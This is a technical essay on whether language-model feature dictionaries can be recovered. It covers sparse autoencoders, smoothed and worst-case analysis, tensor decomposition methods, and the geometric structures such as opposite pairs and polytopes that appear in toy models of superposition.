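# Do the feature dictionaries of language models look like randomly perturbed instances or like structured worst cases?

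## Feature dictionaries and what makes one hard to recover

A feature dictionary is a list of directions inside a language model, one for each property of the text that the model represents. Training produces this list, if it exists at all, and researchers have to infer it from the numbers that the model computes as it processes text.

Those numbers are the model's activations. At each layer, and for each token (a word or a piece of one), the model computes a vector of n numbers, where n runs into the thousands for a large model. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a property such as "this text is in French" corresponds to one fixed direction in that n-dimensional space, and the activation vector is a sum of such directions, each scaled by how strongly its property is present. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, survey the evidence and conclude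 that the hypothesis works for some properties and fails for others. Where it works, it amounts to an equation:

x = Az + noise

Here x is the activation vector, and the dictionary A is a matrix whose m columns a₁, …, aₘ are the feature directions, each of length one. The vector z lists how strongly each feature is present. Most properties are absent from most texts, so z is sparse, with at most k of its m entries nonzero on any one input. The features active on an input form its support. Dictionary learning is the problem of recovering A from many samples of x without knowing z, which Olshausen and Field formalised in the 1990s.

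A space of n dimensions has at most n mutually perpendicular directions, and language models seem to represent many more properties than that. Representing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition, and it forces some of the feature directions to overlap. A dictionary of m features is called overcomplete when m is greater than n.

Sparse features can overlap and still rarely be misread. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest case, two features that share a single number. The features point in opposite directions, so the stored value is z₁ − z₂, where z₁ and z₂ are their strengths. A ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, reads the first feature from the stored value and the second from its negative. If each feature's strength is either zero or one, this readout fails only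 when both are present, because they cancel. If each feature is independently present on one input in a hundred, that happens on one input in ten thousand. Storing only the first feature would fail on one input in a hundred, whenever the second is present.

### What a sparse autoencoder computes

The usual tool for estimating A is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network with one hidden layer that learns to rebuild activations from a few active parts:

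ẑ = σ(Wx + b)  (encoder)

x̂ = Dẑ + b′  (decoder)

The encoder multiplies x by a matrix, adds an offset and applies a function σ that leaves most entries at zero. The entries of the result, ẑ, are the latents. In the older design, σ is the ReLU, and training minimises the squared error between x and x̂ plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the latents. The penalty pushes weak latents to zero. In the TopK design, σ keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero, so no penalty is needed for sparsity. The decoder adds up the columns of D, weighted by the latents. Designers of penalised SAEs typically fix the length of those columns at one, because training could otherwise lower the penalty just by shrinking the latents and lengthening the columns.

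Classical dictionary learning solves a separate optimisation problem for every x. An SAE's encoder makes a single pass, which is a large part of why SAEs scale to billions of tokens. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, suspect that such a simple encoder cannot find the codes that the classical theorems are about.

A model's true dictionary A is distinct from the learned dictionary D, which is the output of one autoencoder training run. Theorems about recovery put their conditions on A, but most published measurements are of D, because only D is available to measure. Nelson and colleagues point out that without access to the true features, nobody can check directly that D matches A. Researchers can still check whether two training runs agree, since two runs that disagree cannot both have recovered all of A. Barez and colleagues report that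 often fewer than half of the features survive a change of random seed.

The gap matters especially for geometry. ReLU and TopK latents are never negative in practice, so if the model uses one direction with both positive and negative strengths, the autoencoder needs two latents to represent it, one along d and one along −d. Trained SAEs often contain such pairs. A pair in D is therefore weak evidence that the model itself has two opposing features.

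### Three standpoints for judging an algorithm

Whether the dictionary A can be recovered depends on the particular A. *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)* (Roughgarden, 2020) compares three ways theorists handle this dependence.

Worst-case analysis scores an algorithm by its performance on the least favourable input. A good score is a very strong guarantee, but an algorithm with a bad score may still work well in practice. The standard example is the simplex method for linear programming (optimising a linear quantity under linear constraints), which takes exponential time on contrived inputs but routinely solves problems with millions of variables.

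Average-case analysis measures expected performance on randomly drawn inputs. But random inputs differ from typical ones. *Smoothed Complexity Theory* (2012) notes that random instances tend to have very special properties. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, with no opposite pairs or rings, so a theorem about random dictionaries may not apply to a model whose dictionary contains such pairs or rings.

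Smoothed analysis, which Spielman and Teng introduced to explain the simplex method, sits between worst-case and average-case analysis. An adversary picks any input, random noise shifts it slightly, and the algorithm is judged by its expected performance on the shifted input when the adversary has chosen as harmfully as possible. For dictionaries, *Smoothed Analysis in Unsupervised Learning via Decoupling* (Bhaskara, Chen and colleagues, 2018) adds independent Gaussian noise of variance ρ²/n to each coordinate of each hidden vector, which gives a shift of typical length ρ. At ρ = 0 this is worst-case analysis, and as ρ grows it approaches the average case. Several problems closely related to dictionary learning are intractable in the worst case but become tractable once ρ is positive and not too small.

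Someone using the simplex method on a linear program can add the noise by hand, but someone studying a language model sees only samples of x. Bhaskara and colleagues remark of such learning problems in general that perturbing the samples does not have the same effect as perturbing the hidden parameters. Training must already have put the randomness into A, so calling a dictionary smoothed is an empirical claim about the model.

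### Coherence and generic position

Two measures of a dictionary's geometry come up constantly, and they are easy to confuse.

Coherence is the largest absolute cosine between any two directions in a dictionary. In a plane, two perpendicular directions have coherence 0, and three directions at 120° to one another have coherence 1/2, the lowest possible for three. In general, the coherence of m directions in n dimensions is at least √((m − n)/(n(m − 1))), which is called the Welch bound. For 131,072 features in 4,096 dimensions, the bound is about 0.015, while the same number of random directions would have a coherence of roughly 0.1. An opposite pair, a and −a, has coherence 1, the same as two copies of one direction, because the definition ignores sign.

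Generic position means the absence of exact algebraic coincidences. For example, two directions in a plane are in generic position unless they lie on the same line. Opposite directions do lie on the same line, but rotating one of them by one degree puts the pair in generic position and only lowers its coherence from 1 to 0.9998. A small random shift therefore produces generic position with probability one but barely changes coherence, so it hardly helps when a guarantee requires low coherence.

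The three directions at 120° have a different defect. They sum to zero, so an input with all three features equally active produces the same activation as an input with none. Shifting the directions a little does not help, because two dimensions are too few for three features at once, and slightly unequal strengths will still cancel. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016) state in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* that if n is at least 2k, almost every dictionary sends different k-sparse codes to different activations.

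### Three kinds of trouble

"Hard in the worst case" can mean that the data don't determine the dictionary, that a little noise in the data can make the recovered dictionary wrong, or that finding the dictionary takes too long. Evidence about geometry is much more relevant to some of these problems than to others.

**No unique answer.** Suppose first that the dictionary A is known and only the code z has to be recovered. The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent, and a code is guaranteed to be the sparsest one possible if it uses fewer than half that many features. A dictionary with an opposite pair has spark 2, so the guarantee covers only codes with nothing active. The code can still be unique without this guarantee. Strengths (2, 1) and (1, 0) on an opposite pair give the same activation, but this ambiguity doesn't arise if strengths are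 never negative and the two features never occur together.

When A is also unknown, which features occur together matters as much as their directions. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) observes, reconstruction alone cannot distinguish two features that always occur together. This is true whatever their directions. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) prove uniqueness under two conditions. The length of Av must be at least a fixed fraction of the length of v whenever v has at most 2k nonzero entries, and every set of k features must occur together in sufficiently varied strengths. Then no other dictionary that meets the length condition describes the activations exactly with as few columns and as few active features, and one with fewer columns must sometimes use at least twice as many active features. Two features with exactly opposite directions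 violate the length condition, because Av is zero when both have strength one.

Real text surely never shows every combination of k features. Garfinkle and Hillar's result requires far fewer combinations, and it also shows that an exact linear dependence among feature directions can be harmless. For example, a dictionary could have five perpendicular directions and a sixth along the sum of the first, third and fifth, with only neighbours in the ring 1, 2, …, 6 occurring together. The first, third, fifth and sixth directions are linearly dependent, but the data still determine the dictionary because no two neighbouring pairs together contain all four.

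A dictionary in generic position can still be too sensitive to noise. Two directions one degree apart are in generic position, so without noise their strengths are fully determined. But their least singular value, which measures how far they are from being linearly dependent, is about 0.012, so solving for the strengths can multiply any noise in x by about 81. *On the stable recovery of the sparsest overcomplete representations* (2010) proves that every code unique by the spark test is also stable, meaning that its error is at most some multiple of the noise, but that multiple can be large. For an algorithm to run on a reasonable number of samples, Bhaskara and colleagues typically need the least singular values of certain matrices built from A to be at least one over a polynomial in n, whereas generic position guarantees only that they are not zero.

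A dictionary can be hard to recover because computing it takes too long. Tillmann (2014) proved in *On the Computational Intractability of Exact and Approximate Dictionary Learning* that finding the dictionary which represents given data most sparsely is NP-hard, so no algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time unless P = NP. This holds even when m = n, where there is no superposition. The problem is also strongly NP-hard, so the hardness does not depend on ill-conditioned inputs. The proof encodes a graph-cutting problem in a matrix of zeros and ones and does not rely on nearly parallel directions.

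Randomness does not always remove this difficulty. In the planted clique problem, the task is to find a fully connected group of vertices hidden in a random graph. With a million vertices, a group somewhat larger than 40 can in principle be identified, but the best known polynomial-time methods need a group on the order of 1,000. *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (2025) calls this a "possible-but-hard" regime. Similar gaps appear in the decomposition of random tensors, a problem closely related to dictionary learning.

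Known algorithms work better when a dictionary's columns are nearly orthogonal. *New Algorithms for Learning Incoherent and Overcomplete Dictionaries* (Arora, Ge and Moitra, 2013) shows how to learn an overcomplete dictionary in polynomial time when no two columns have an inner product above μ/√n, for a modest μ, and the sparse codes come from a suitable distribution. The theorem does not cover a model with one strongly coherent pair of features, but another algorithm may still recover that model's dictionary quickly. Structure in a dictionary can therefore show that the answer is ambiguous or fragile, but it is weak evidence about running time.

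### When a structured dictionary still counts as smoothed

Suppose someone establishes that a model's feature directions form a pattern: opposite pairs, the corners of a polytope (a many-dimensional solid with flat faces), points around a circle, or a tree of general and specific concepts. It is tempting to conclude that smoothed guarantees cannot apply. But the adversary in smoothed analysis is free to start from exactly such a pattern. Write each direction as

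aᵢ = pᵢ + gᵢ

where pᵢ is the feature's ideal place in the pattern and gᵢ is its departure from that place. The guarantees allow any pᵢ and put their demands on gᵢ. If the departures behave like independent random noise across all n dimensions, with a typical length ρ that is not too small, the dictionary is smoothed however regular the pattern looks.

Departures from the pattern can satisfy the definition and still be too small to be useful. The lower bounds that Bhaskara and colleagues prove shrink as a power of ρ/n, so departures the size of rounding error give a guarantee too weak to use. ρ is also hard to measure. A two-dimensional plot of a ring or a pentagon shows the pᵢ but omits any part of gᵢ that lies in other dimensions, and a departure measured in a learned dictionary may be the autoencoder's own estimation error rather than a property of the model. For each kind of structure,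 we therefore need to know how far the true directions depart from the pattern, in how many dimensions, and whether each feature departs independently of its neighbours.

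## What smoothed analysis promises and what a random perturbation repairs

The smoothed guarantees for dictionaries apply to algorithms that average products of coordinates over many activations, arrange the averages in a large array, and extract the feature directions from it. These algorithms never decompose an individual activation into its features. Vijayaraghavan (2020), in *Efficient Tensor Decomposition*, credits the general approach, the method of moments, to the statistician Karl Pearson.

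### From activations to a tensor

The simplest such average is the covariance. If the strengths zᵢ vary independently with variances vᵢ, the covariance of x, ignoring noise, is the sum of the matrices vᵢaᵢaᵢᵀ. The covariance does not determine the directions aᵢ, because two perpendicular features of equal variance give the same covariance as any other perpendicular pair in their plane. Bhaskara, Charikar and colleagues (2013), in *Smoothed Analysis of Tensor Decompositions*, call this the rotation problem and trace it to Charles Spearman's work of 1904.

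Fourth-order averages usually avoid it. The fourth cumulant of a quantity y with mean zero is

κ(y) = E[y⁴] − 3(E[y²])²

where E denotes an average. It vanishes when y is Gaussian, and the fourth cumulant of a sum of independent quantities is the sum of their fourth cumulants. So if the strengths are independent and we measure everything from its mean, then for any direction u

κ(u·x) = κ(z₁)(a₁·u)⁴ + … + κ(zₘ)(aₘ·u)⁴

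Knowing this number for every u is equivalent to knowing the fourth cumulant tensor

T = Σᵢ κ(zᵢ) aᵢ⊗aᵢ⊗aᵢ⊗aᵢ

an array with n⁴ entries. The fourth tensor power aᵢ⊗aᵢ⊗aᵢ⊗aᵢ lists every product of four coordinates of aᵢ. Gaussian noise in the activations contributes nothing to T.

Sparse features show up well in T. A feature that is present with strength one on 1% of inputs has variance 0.0099 and fourth cumulant 0.0093. But an on-off feature that is present on about 21% of inputs has a fourth cumulant of zero, so it does not appear in T.

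Recovering A when the strengths are independent and non-Gaussian is called independent component analysis. *Fourier PCA and Robust Tensor Decomposition* (Goyal, Vempala and Xiao, 2013) gave the first algorithm that provably solves it in polynomial time when there are more directions than dimensions. The algorithm allows Gaussian noise and requires only a nondegeneracy condition on the columns of A.

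### From the tensor to the directions

T has four indices. Grouping them in pairs turns it into an n² × n² matrix:

T = UKUᵀ

Here K is a diagonal matrix of the cumulants, and the columns of U are the tensor squares aᵢ⊗aᵢ. Using tensor squares lets the method handle m > n. For example, when n = 768 and m = 4,096, the directions must be linearly dependent because there are more of them than dimensions. Their tensor squares can still be linearly independent, because they lie in a space of n(n + 1)/2 = 295,296 dimensions.

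Bhaskara and colleagues (2018) analyse an algorithm by Cardoso that works from T as follows, assuming for simplicity that all the cumulants are positive.

1. Compute the m leading eigenvectors of the n² × n² matrix. They span the same space as the tensor squares, but each is a mixture of many squares, so the rotation problem is back.
2. Look for the mixtures that are themselves tensor squares. When reshaped into an n × n matrix, a tensor square has rank one, and Cardoso's trick is a function Φ of two matrices that vanishes when both are the same symmetric rank-one matrix. Requiring Φ to vanish gives quadratic equations in the mixing weights. Replacing each product of two weights by a single new unknown makes the equations linear.
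3. Pick a random symmetric solution of the linear equations. Its eigenvectors are the mixing weights.
4. Form the mixtures, reshape each into an n × n matrix, and read off aᵢ as its leading singular vector, up to sign.

This requires two matrices, U and M, to be far from singular. M has a column Φ(aᵢ⊗aᵢ, aⱼ⊗aⱼ) for every pair of features. The condition on U is not enough by itself. For example, three directions at 120° in a plane have independent tensor squares, but those squares span all the symmetric matrices on the plane, so every direction in the plane passes the rank-one test. T doesn't determine the three directions either. If their cumulants are equal, the sum of (aᵢ·u)⁴ is 9/8 of the fourth power of the length of u's projection onto the plane, so rotating all three directions together within the plane leaves T unchanged.

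Fifth cumulants offer a way around M if they are nonzero (they are zero for features whose strengths are symmetric about their mean). Vijayaraghavan groups the five indices as two, two and one, and applies a method that goes back to Jennrich. Combining the slices along the last index with two different sets of random weights gives two matrices, UD₁Uᵀ and UD₂Uᵀ, with D₁ and D₂ diagonal. Multiplying the first by the pseudoinverse of the second gives a matrix whose eigenvectors are the tensor squares. This requires the tensor squares to be far from linearly dependent and no two directions to be nearly parallel. It also requires a larger array, with about 3 × 10¹⁴ entries at n = 768.

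Even the fourth-order version is useful for proofs rather than computation at this scale, because T has about 15 billion distinct entries for n = 768 and M has 8.4 million columns.

### The bound and its numbers

T comes from data, so linear independence of the tensor squares is not enough. *New Tools for Smoothed Analysis* (Bhaskara, Evert and colleagues, 2024) states that the least singular value of the tensor squares determines both the number of samples needed and the running time.

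In the worst case, tensoring gains very little. If any n columns of U are independent, and the same is true of V, then any 2n − 1 of the products uᵢ⊗vᵢ are independent, and this bound can't be improved in general. At n = 768, it covers 1,535 features. Bhaskara, Charikar and colleagues showed that after a random perturbation these counts multiply instead of adding. Up to n^ℓ/2 products of ℓ perturbed vectors are independent, with a least singular value of at least (ρ/n)^(3^ℓ). For ℓ = 2 this lower bound is (ρ/n)⁹, or about 10⁻³⁵ when n = 768 and ρ = 0.1. They also prove a separate result for ℓ = 2 with a better but unspecified power of n.

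Anari, Daskalakis and colleagues (2018), in *Smoothed Analysis of Discrete Tensor Decomposition and Assemblies of Neurons*, cut the exponent from 3^ℓ to ℓ and also allowed perturbations that take discrete values. Both of these results assume that the ℓ vectors in each product receive separate perturbations. In a tensor square the same vector appears twice, with the same noise. Theorem 2.1 of the 2018 paper by Bhaskara and colleagues handles this case. For tensor powers it reads

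least singular value of (a₁^⊗ℓ, …, aₘ^⊗ℓ) ≥ c · (ρ/n)^ℓ / √m

where c depends only on ℓ, and m may be nearly as large as the dimension of the space of symmetric tensors. The probability of failure is at most m·exp(−c′n), for another constant c′. A small failure probability matters more here than in most randomised algorithms, because the perturbation happens once. If training has produced a bad dictionary, nobody can ask for another draw.

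The proof shows, one feature at a time, that each tensor square has a component of length at least c(ρ/n)^ℓ outside the span of all the others. The least singular value is then at least the smallest of these lengths divided by √m. The proof is hard because the noise has few random numbers relative to the coordinates they determine. For n = 768 and ℓ = 2, only 768 random numbers determine all 295,296 coordinates of a tensor square.

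With n = 768, m = 4,096, ℓ = 2 and ρ = 0.1, and the unknown constant set to one, the bound is

(0.1/768)² / 64 ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹⁰

This is useless in practice. U appears twice in T = UKUᵀ, so the weakest combination of features has a strength in T of about 7 × 10⁻²⁰, the square of this number. Estimating even one average to within ε takes on the order of 1/ε² samples, or about 2 × 10³⁸ here, while a corpus of ten trillion tokens supplies 10¹³.

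For comparison, suppose the 4,096 directions were completely random. Under the Marchenko–Pastur law for singular values of large random matrices, the least singular value of m random unit vectors in N dimensions is near 1 − √(m/N). Treating the tensor squares as random vectors in N = 295,296 dimensions gives 0.88. This is an estimate, since tensor squares have much less randomness than such vectors, but it should be close at this size.

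A dictionary with ρ = 0.1 has a guaranteed value of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, while a random one has a typical value of 0.88. The guaranteed value is a lower bound that must hold for every starting pattern an adversary could choose, and Vijayaraghavan notes that the right dependence on n is not known, so the gap should not be read as the effect of structure. Proofs for random dictionaries are easier because they can show that the relevant matrix stays close to its average. Bhaskara and colleagues explain in the 2024 paper that this argument fails for smoothed dictionaries because the starting pattern is arbitrary.

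To see how loose the floor can be, let the adversary put all 4,096 directions at a single point p, and let the perturbation move each by 0.1. Each tensor square is then

p⊗p + p⊗gᵢ + gᵢ⊗p + gᵢ⊗gᵢ

There are more features than dimensions, so some combinations of the squares cancel the first three terms completely, but none cancels the last term, which behaves like a random dictionary's tensor squares scaled down by ρ² = 0.01. The least singular value is therefore about 0.01 × 0.88 ≈ 0.009. This is thirty million times the floor, even though every pair of features has a cosine of about 0.99.

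The other parts of the guarantee are loose too. The 2018 theorem about Cardoso's algorithm requires the total error in T to be below ε^c divided by a power c′ of the condition numbers of U and M (a condition number is the largest singular value divided by the smallest). Bhaskara and colleagues did not optimise these exponents. A naive reading of their proof puts both around 8, and they expect that this can be improved. For a random dictionary of the same shape, the condition number of U is only about 2.9, but with a target error of ε = 0.1 the theorem still allows an error in T of at most 2 × 10⁻¹², which implies some 10²³ samples. Since the theorem gives an impractical sample count even for a dictionary as favourable as a random one, we can infer little about a dictionary's structure from an impractical count.

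### A better bound from private components

For features that share a subspace, a short calculation gives a much better answer, and it doesn't need randomness at all. Suppose a family of related features has the form

aᵢ = sᵢ + r·uᵢ

where the sᵢ all lie in one shared subspace. The uᵢ are unit vectors, perpendicular to that subspace and to one another. Each feature has a private component of length r, and its shared part sᵢ has length √(1 − r²).

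Now form the Gram matrix G of the tensor squares, the table of their inner products. As Vijayaraghavan, in *Smoothed Analysis of Tensor Decompositions and Learning*, points out, the inner product of two tensor squares is the square of the original inner product:

Gᵢⱼ = (aᵢ·aⱼ)²

For two different features the private parts drop out, and Gᵢⱼ = (sᵢ·sⱼ)². On the diagonal, Gᵢᵢ = 1, whereas (sᵢ·sᵢ)² = (1 − r²)². If H is the matrix with entries (sᵢ·sⱼ)², then

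G = H + [1 − (1 − r²)²]·I

H is itself a Gram matrix, that of the tensor squares sᵢ⊗sᵢ, so it has no negative eigenvalues. The smallest eigenvalue of G is therefore at least 1 − (1 − r²)², and the least singular value of the tensor squares is at least the square root of that:

√(1 − (1 − r²)²) ≈ 1.41·r for small r

This gives 0.014 for r = 0.01, 0.14 for r = 0.1 and 0.41 for r = 0.3. The bound does not depend on n, the number of features or the arrangement of the shared parts, which may be a ring, a polytope or a heap of identical vectors. Two features whose shared parts are equal or opposite attain it exactly. For r = 0.1, the crude sample count, one over the fourth power of the least singular value, falls from 2 × 10³⁸ to about 2,500. The least singular value therefore no longer makes the count astronomical, but estimating T would still take many more than 2,500 samples, because the count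 ignores the size of the cumulants and the billions of entries.

The pair matrix M also improves, but more slowly, because the same argument gives each pair of features a private part of order r². For three directions at 120°, M is singular at r = 0, and private components of length 0.1 raise its least singular value to at least 0.025.

This can cover only a limited number of features, because each perpendicular private component uses up one dimension. In 768 dimensions, a family of 700 features could share a subspace of at most 68 dimensions. A whole dictionary with m > n can't satisfy the condition, because its private components have to overlap. The heap of 4,096 features at one point is an example, and the value there was of order ρ² rather than ρ. Adding features to a well-behaved family can also only lower the least singular value. The formula is best used on one family at a time, to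 check whether a particular structure is an obstacle.

A random perturbation of size ρ almost automatically gives each feature a private component. In 768 dimensions, nearly all of a random vector lies outside any given subspace of a few dimensions, and two random vectors typically have a cosine of only about 0.04. So r is close to ρ for any family that is small compared with n. This calculation doesn't depend on the perturbation being Gaussian. Systematic components that training gives to individual features would work just as well, as long as the features depart from the pattern in different ways.

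Conversely, a large departure does not help if it keeps the pattern intact. Tilting the plane of a ring moves every feature on it but leaves the ring flat, with r = 0. *Beyond Smoothed Analysis* (2025) raises a similar objection in linear programming, that real linear programs are very sparse, with fewer than 0.1% of their entries nonzero, whereas a Gaussian perturbation makes every entry nonzero. If the noise has to keep the zero entries at zero, the simplex method with Bland's standard pivoting rule takes exponential time even on perturbed inputs. A theorem about typical neighbours of a structured input may not cover the input itself, so the smoothed guarantee may not cover dictionaries in which training preserves a pattern exactly.

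### What a perturbation leaves untouched

Recovery can require low coherence as well as independent tensor squares, and a small random perturbation hardly reduces high coherence. With ρ = 0.1 in 768 dimensions, a cosine of 0.7 becomes about 0.693, give or take 0.004. The algorithm of Arora, Ge and Moitra requires cosines of at most a modest multiple of 1/√n, which is 0.036 for n = 768. Reducing the cosine from 0.7 to 0.036 would take noise more than four times as long as the directions themselves, which would leave little of the original dictionary.

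The same obstacle appears when the dictionary is known and only the code has to be found. One classical sufficient condition, the restricted isometry property, says that A nearly preserves the length of every sparse vector, for example to within a third. Two features with a cosine of 0.7 violate it, since giving them strengths 1 and −1 produces an activation 45% shorter than it should be. A small perturbation leaves that figure at 45%. *Smoothed Analysis in Compressed Sensing* (Aigner-Horev, Hefetz and Trushkin, 2025) calls it "futile" to pursue this property through additive perturbation. The paper does show that a random perturbation can produce a weaker condition, the null space property, which says roughly that no vector A sends to zero is concentrated on a few features. This condition is enough for finding sparse codes by minimising the sum of their absolute strengths. However, the theorem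 keeps the scale of the random entries fixed and requires the entries of the original matrix to stay bounded, so the perturbation is not small but comparable in size to the original matrix.

A highly coherent dictionary can still be learned. Barak, Kelner and Steurer (2014), in *Dictionary Learning and Tensor Decomposition via the Sum-of-Squares Method*, recover dictionaries approximately with no incoherence assumption and no perturbation. They use moments of a high but constant order, and their decomposition tolerates far more error in the tensor than the spectral methods do. Crowding still increases the running time, which depends on the order of the moments and therefore on the largest eigenvalue of AAᵀ. That eigenvalue is about 5.3 for 4,096 directions spread evenly over 768 dimensions, but a hundred features with pairwise cosines of 0.7 raise it to at least 70. Barak and colleagues describe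 the algorithm as efficient only asymptotically.

What their theorem does restrict is how features occur together, and no perturbation of A can help with that. They give the example of two features that are always active together, with independent Gaussian strengths. If this happens on a fraction q of inputs, the pair contributes

3q(1 − q)·[(a₁·u)² + (a₂·u)²]²

to κ(u·x). Replace a₁ and a₂ by cos θ·a₁ + sin θ·a₂ and −sin θ·a₁ + cos θ·a₂, and the bracket stays the same for every u. So does the entire distribution of the activations, which means that no algorithm can recover the pair. Perturbing a₁ and a₂ beforehand merely moves the ambiguity to a slightly different plane.

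Weaker dependence also causes problems. The formula for T holds for independent strengths. When a specific feature such as "poodle" occurs only where "dog" does, T gains cross terms like a₁⊗a₁⊗a₂⊗a₂, which the Cardoso and Jennrich methods do not allow for. Perturbing the dictionary does not remove these terms.

Continuous families of features are outside the model altogether. Suppose a model represents an angle by a point on a circle in some plane, so that any direction in the plane can occur. There is then no finite list of columns to perturb one by one. Perturbing the two axes of the plane only tilts it. If all angles are equally common and the feature is rare, its fourth cumulant is proportional to

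[(e₁·u)² + (e₂·u)²]²

where e₁ and e₂ are perpendicular unit vectors in the plane. This is the same expression as for the pair of features that always occur together, if those two are perpendicular. It is also the expression for three equally strong independent features at 120°. The fourth cumulant can't tell these three cases apart, and an algorithm given the circle could return any trio of directions at 120° as its answer. A perturbation rescues only the case of the three independent features, by giving each a private component.

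Smoothed guarantees exist for a simpler problem, subspace clustering, in which every data point lies in one of several unknown subspaces and the task is to find them. A language model's activation rarely fits this setting, because it usually adds up many features instead of lying in the subspace of just one. Bhaskara, Evert and colleagues (2024) prove two conjectures that complete a smoothed guarantee for a subspace clustering algorithm. They also retract a smoothed guarantee from an earlier version of the paper, for decomposing sums of cubes of quadratic polynomials, because the proof contained an error.

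Noise in the activations can't substitute for a perturbation of the dictionary. The departure gᵢ is the same every time feature i occurs, so it remains after averaging and becomes part of T. Activation noise changes with every input, and if it is Gaussian and independent of the features, it contributes nothing to the fourth cumulant. More data then only brings the estimate closer to the T of the unperturbed dictionary, with all its degeneracies.

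Adding noise to T itself would not help either. Vijayaraghavan compares this with perturbing the feature directions, which gives about n random numbers per feature. Perturbing the whole tensor gives n⁴ random numbers at order four, but an efficient algorithm for tensors perturbed this way would probably yield good approximation algorithms for worst-case tensors, since anyone can add random noise to a given tensor and then run the algorithm.

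## Opposite pairs and polytopes in toy models of superposition

In a toy model the researchers choose the features, so they can read the true dictionary off the weights. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained many such models and found the feature directions arranged in regular shapes. If language models arrange their features this way, some of the exact coincidences that make tensor methods fail would be common in their dictionaries.

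### The model and its shapes

The network compresses m feature strengths into n numbers and then tries to rebuild them:

x = Wz

z′ = ReLU(Wᵀx + b)

Each column wᵢ of W is a feature direction times a length, and training can drop a feature by shrinking its length to zero. The model uses W both to write the features and to read them, and b is a list of offsets. Each strength zᵢ is zero with probability S and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1, independently of the others. Training minimises the average of Σᵢ Iᵢ(zᵢ − z′ᵢ)², where the importance Iᵢ weights the error on feature i.

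When every feature is always present (S = 0), the network represents the n most important features in perpendicular directions and drops the others. As S rises, it stores more features than it has dimensions. The less important features overlap first, in opposite pairs.

For their main sweep, Elhage and colleagues gave a network 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions and varied S. They plotted n divided by the sum of the squared column lengths, which is roughly the number of dimensions per stored feature. The curve flattened at 1 and again, over a wide range of sparsity, at 1/2. To see what individual features were doing, they defined the dimensionality of a feature:

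Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (ŵᵢ·wⱼ)²

where ŵᵢ is wᵢ scaled to length one. A feature perpendicular to all others has D = 1. Each member of an opposite pair has D = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2, and each corner of an equilateral triangle, where the cosines are −1/2, has D = 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3.

The trained features clustered at a few fractions, each equal to the number of dimensions a shape occupies divided by its number of corners. The fractions were 3/4 for tetrahedra, 2/3 for triangles, 1/2 for opposite pairs, 2/5 for pentagons and 3/8 for square antiprisms (two parallel squares, one turned by 45°).

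One network can hold many shapes at once, each in its own block of dimensions perpendicular to all the other blocks. Elhage and colleagues call this a tegum product. It explains why the features of a triangular bipyramid, which has five corners in three dimensions, clustered at 2/3 and 1/2 rather than at 3/5. The bipyramid is a triangle (three features in two dimensions) plus an opposite pair perpendicular to it (two features in one dimension).

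### Why the loss favours them

When features are very sparse, most nonzero inputs have just one active feature. Suppose feature i is active with strength s, all columns have length one and the offsets are zero. The network's output for feature j is then ReLU(s·aᵢ·aⱼ), which is zero whenever the two directions are at least 90° apart, so negative overlap causes no error on these inputs.

In n dimensions, at most 2n directions can all be at least 90° apart, and the only way to reach 2n is with n mutually perpendicular opposite pairs. This is probably why the curve is so flat at 1/2. Any set of directions that are all at least 90° apart splits into mutually perpendicular blocks, each with at most one more direction than it has dimensions. Opposite pairs, triangles and tetrahedra are the blocks with the most directions in one, two and three dimensions.

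When two features are active, however, a triangle gives a lower error than an opposite pair. If both features in an opposite pair have strength one, they cancel, and the squared error is 2. If two features in a triangle have strength one, each is read as 1/2, and the squared error is 1/2. But the triangle uses 2/3 of a dimension per feature, compared with 1/2 for the pair.

Storing more than 2n features forces some angles below 90°, which makes the offsets useful. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) derives the exact loss for inputs with one active feature. In its pentagon, the columns have length 1.17 and the offsets are −0.28. A feature at full strength adds 0.42 to the reading of each neighbour, and the offset reduces this to 0.14. The feature itself reads as 1.09.

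Elhage and colleagues compare these arrangements of features to the Thomson problem, which is to find how electric charges settle on a sphere. The square antiprism is a known solution for eight charges.

Other losses need not favour small blocks. *Toy Models and Tegum Products* (Jermyn, 2022) considers a loss that sums a penalty over all pairs of features. Splitting the space into blocks makes most pairs exactly perpendicular but increases the overlap between features that share a block. In a numerical calculation with 100,000 features and 10,000 dimensions, several blocks were best when the penalty grew no faster than the square of the cosine between two features. When it grew somewhat faster, a single block was best, because the largest overlaps then dominated the loss.

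### What full use of the dimensions implies

The dimensionalities add up to at most n. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* that the sum reaches n only if the features split into perpendicular blocks, with each block's features spread evenly over its dimensions. "Evenly" means that the matrices wᵢwᵢᵀ in the block add up to a multiple of the identity, so the features form a tight frame.

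Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, derive the same structure from the matrix F = WWᵀ. Their proof has three steps.

1. Give each feature a score ℓᵢ = wᵢᵀF⁺wᵢ, where F⁺ is the pseudoinverse of F. The scores add up to the rank of W, which is at most n.
2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, Dᵢ is at most ℓᵢ, with equality only if wᵢ is an eigenvector of F.
3. If the Dᵢ add up to n, every one of these inequalities must be an equality, so every wᵢ is an eigenvector. Eigenvectors with different eigenvalues are perpendicular, which gives the blocks, and F acts as a multiple of the identity on each block.

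The premise that the Dᵢ add up to n is empirical. Ivanov and colleagues trained 3,200 toy models with 1,024 features and between 16 and 512 dimensions, and the total was close to n in every model. They also prove an approximate version of the result for totals slightly below n. For example, if the total is 1% below n, features at least 10% below their own limits can hold at most 10% of the total score.

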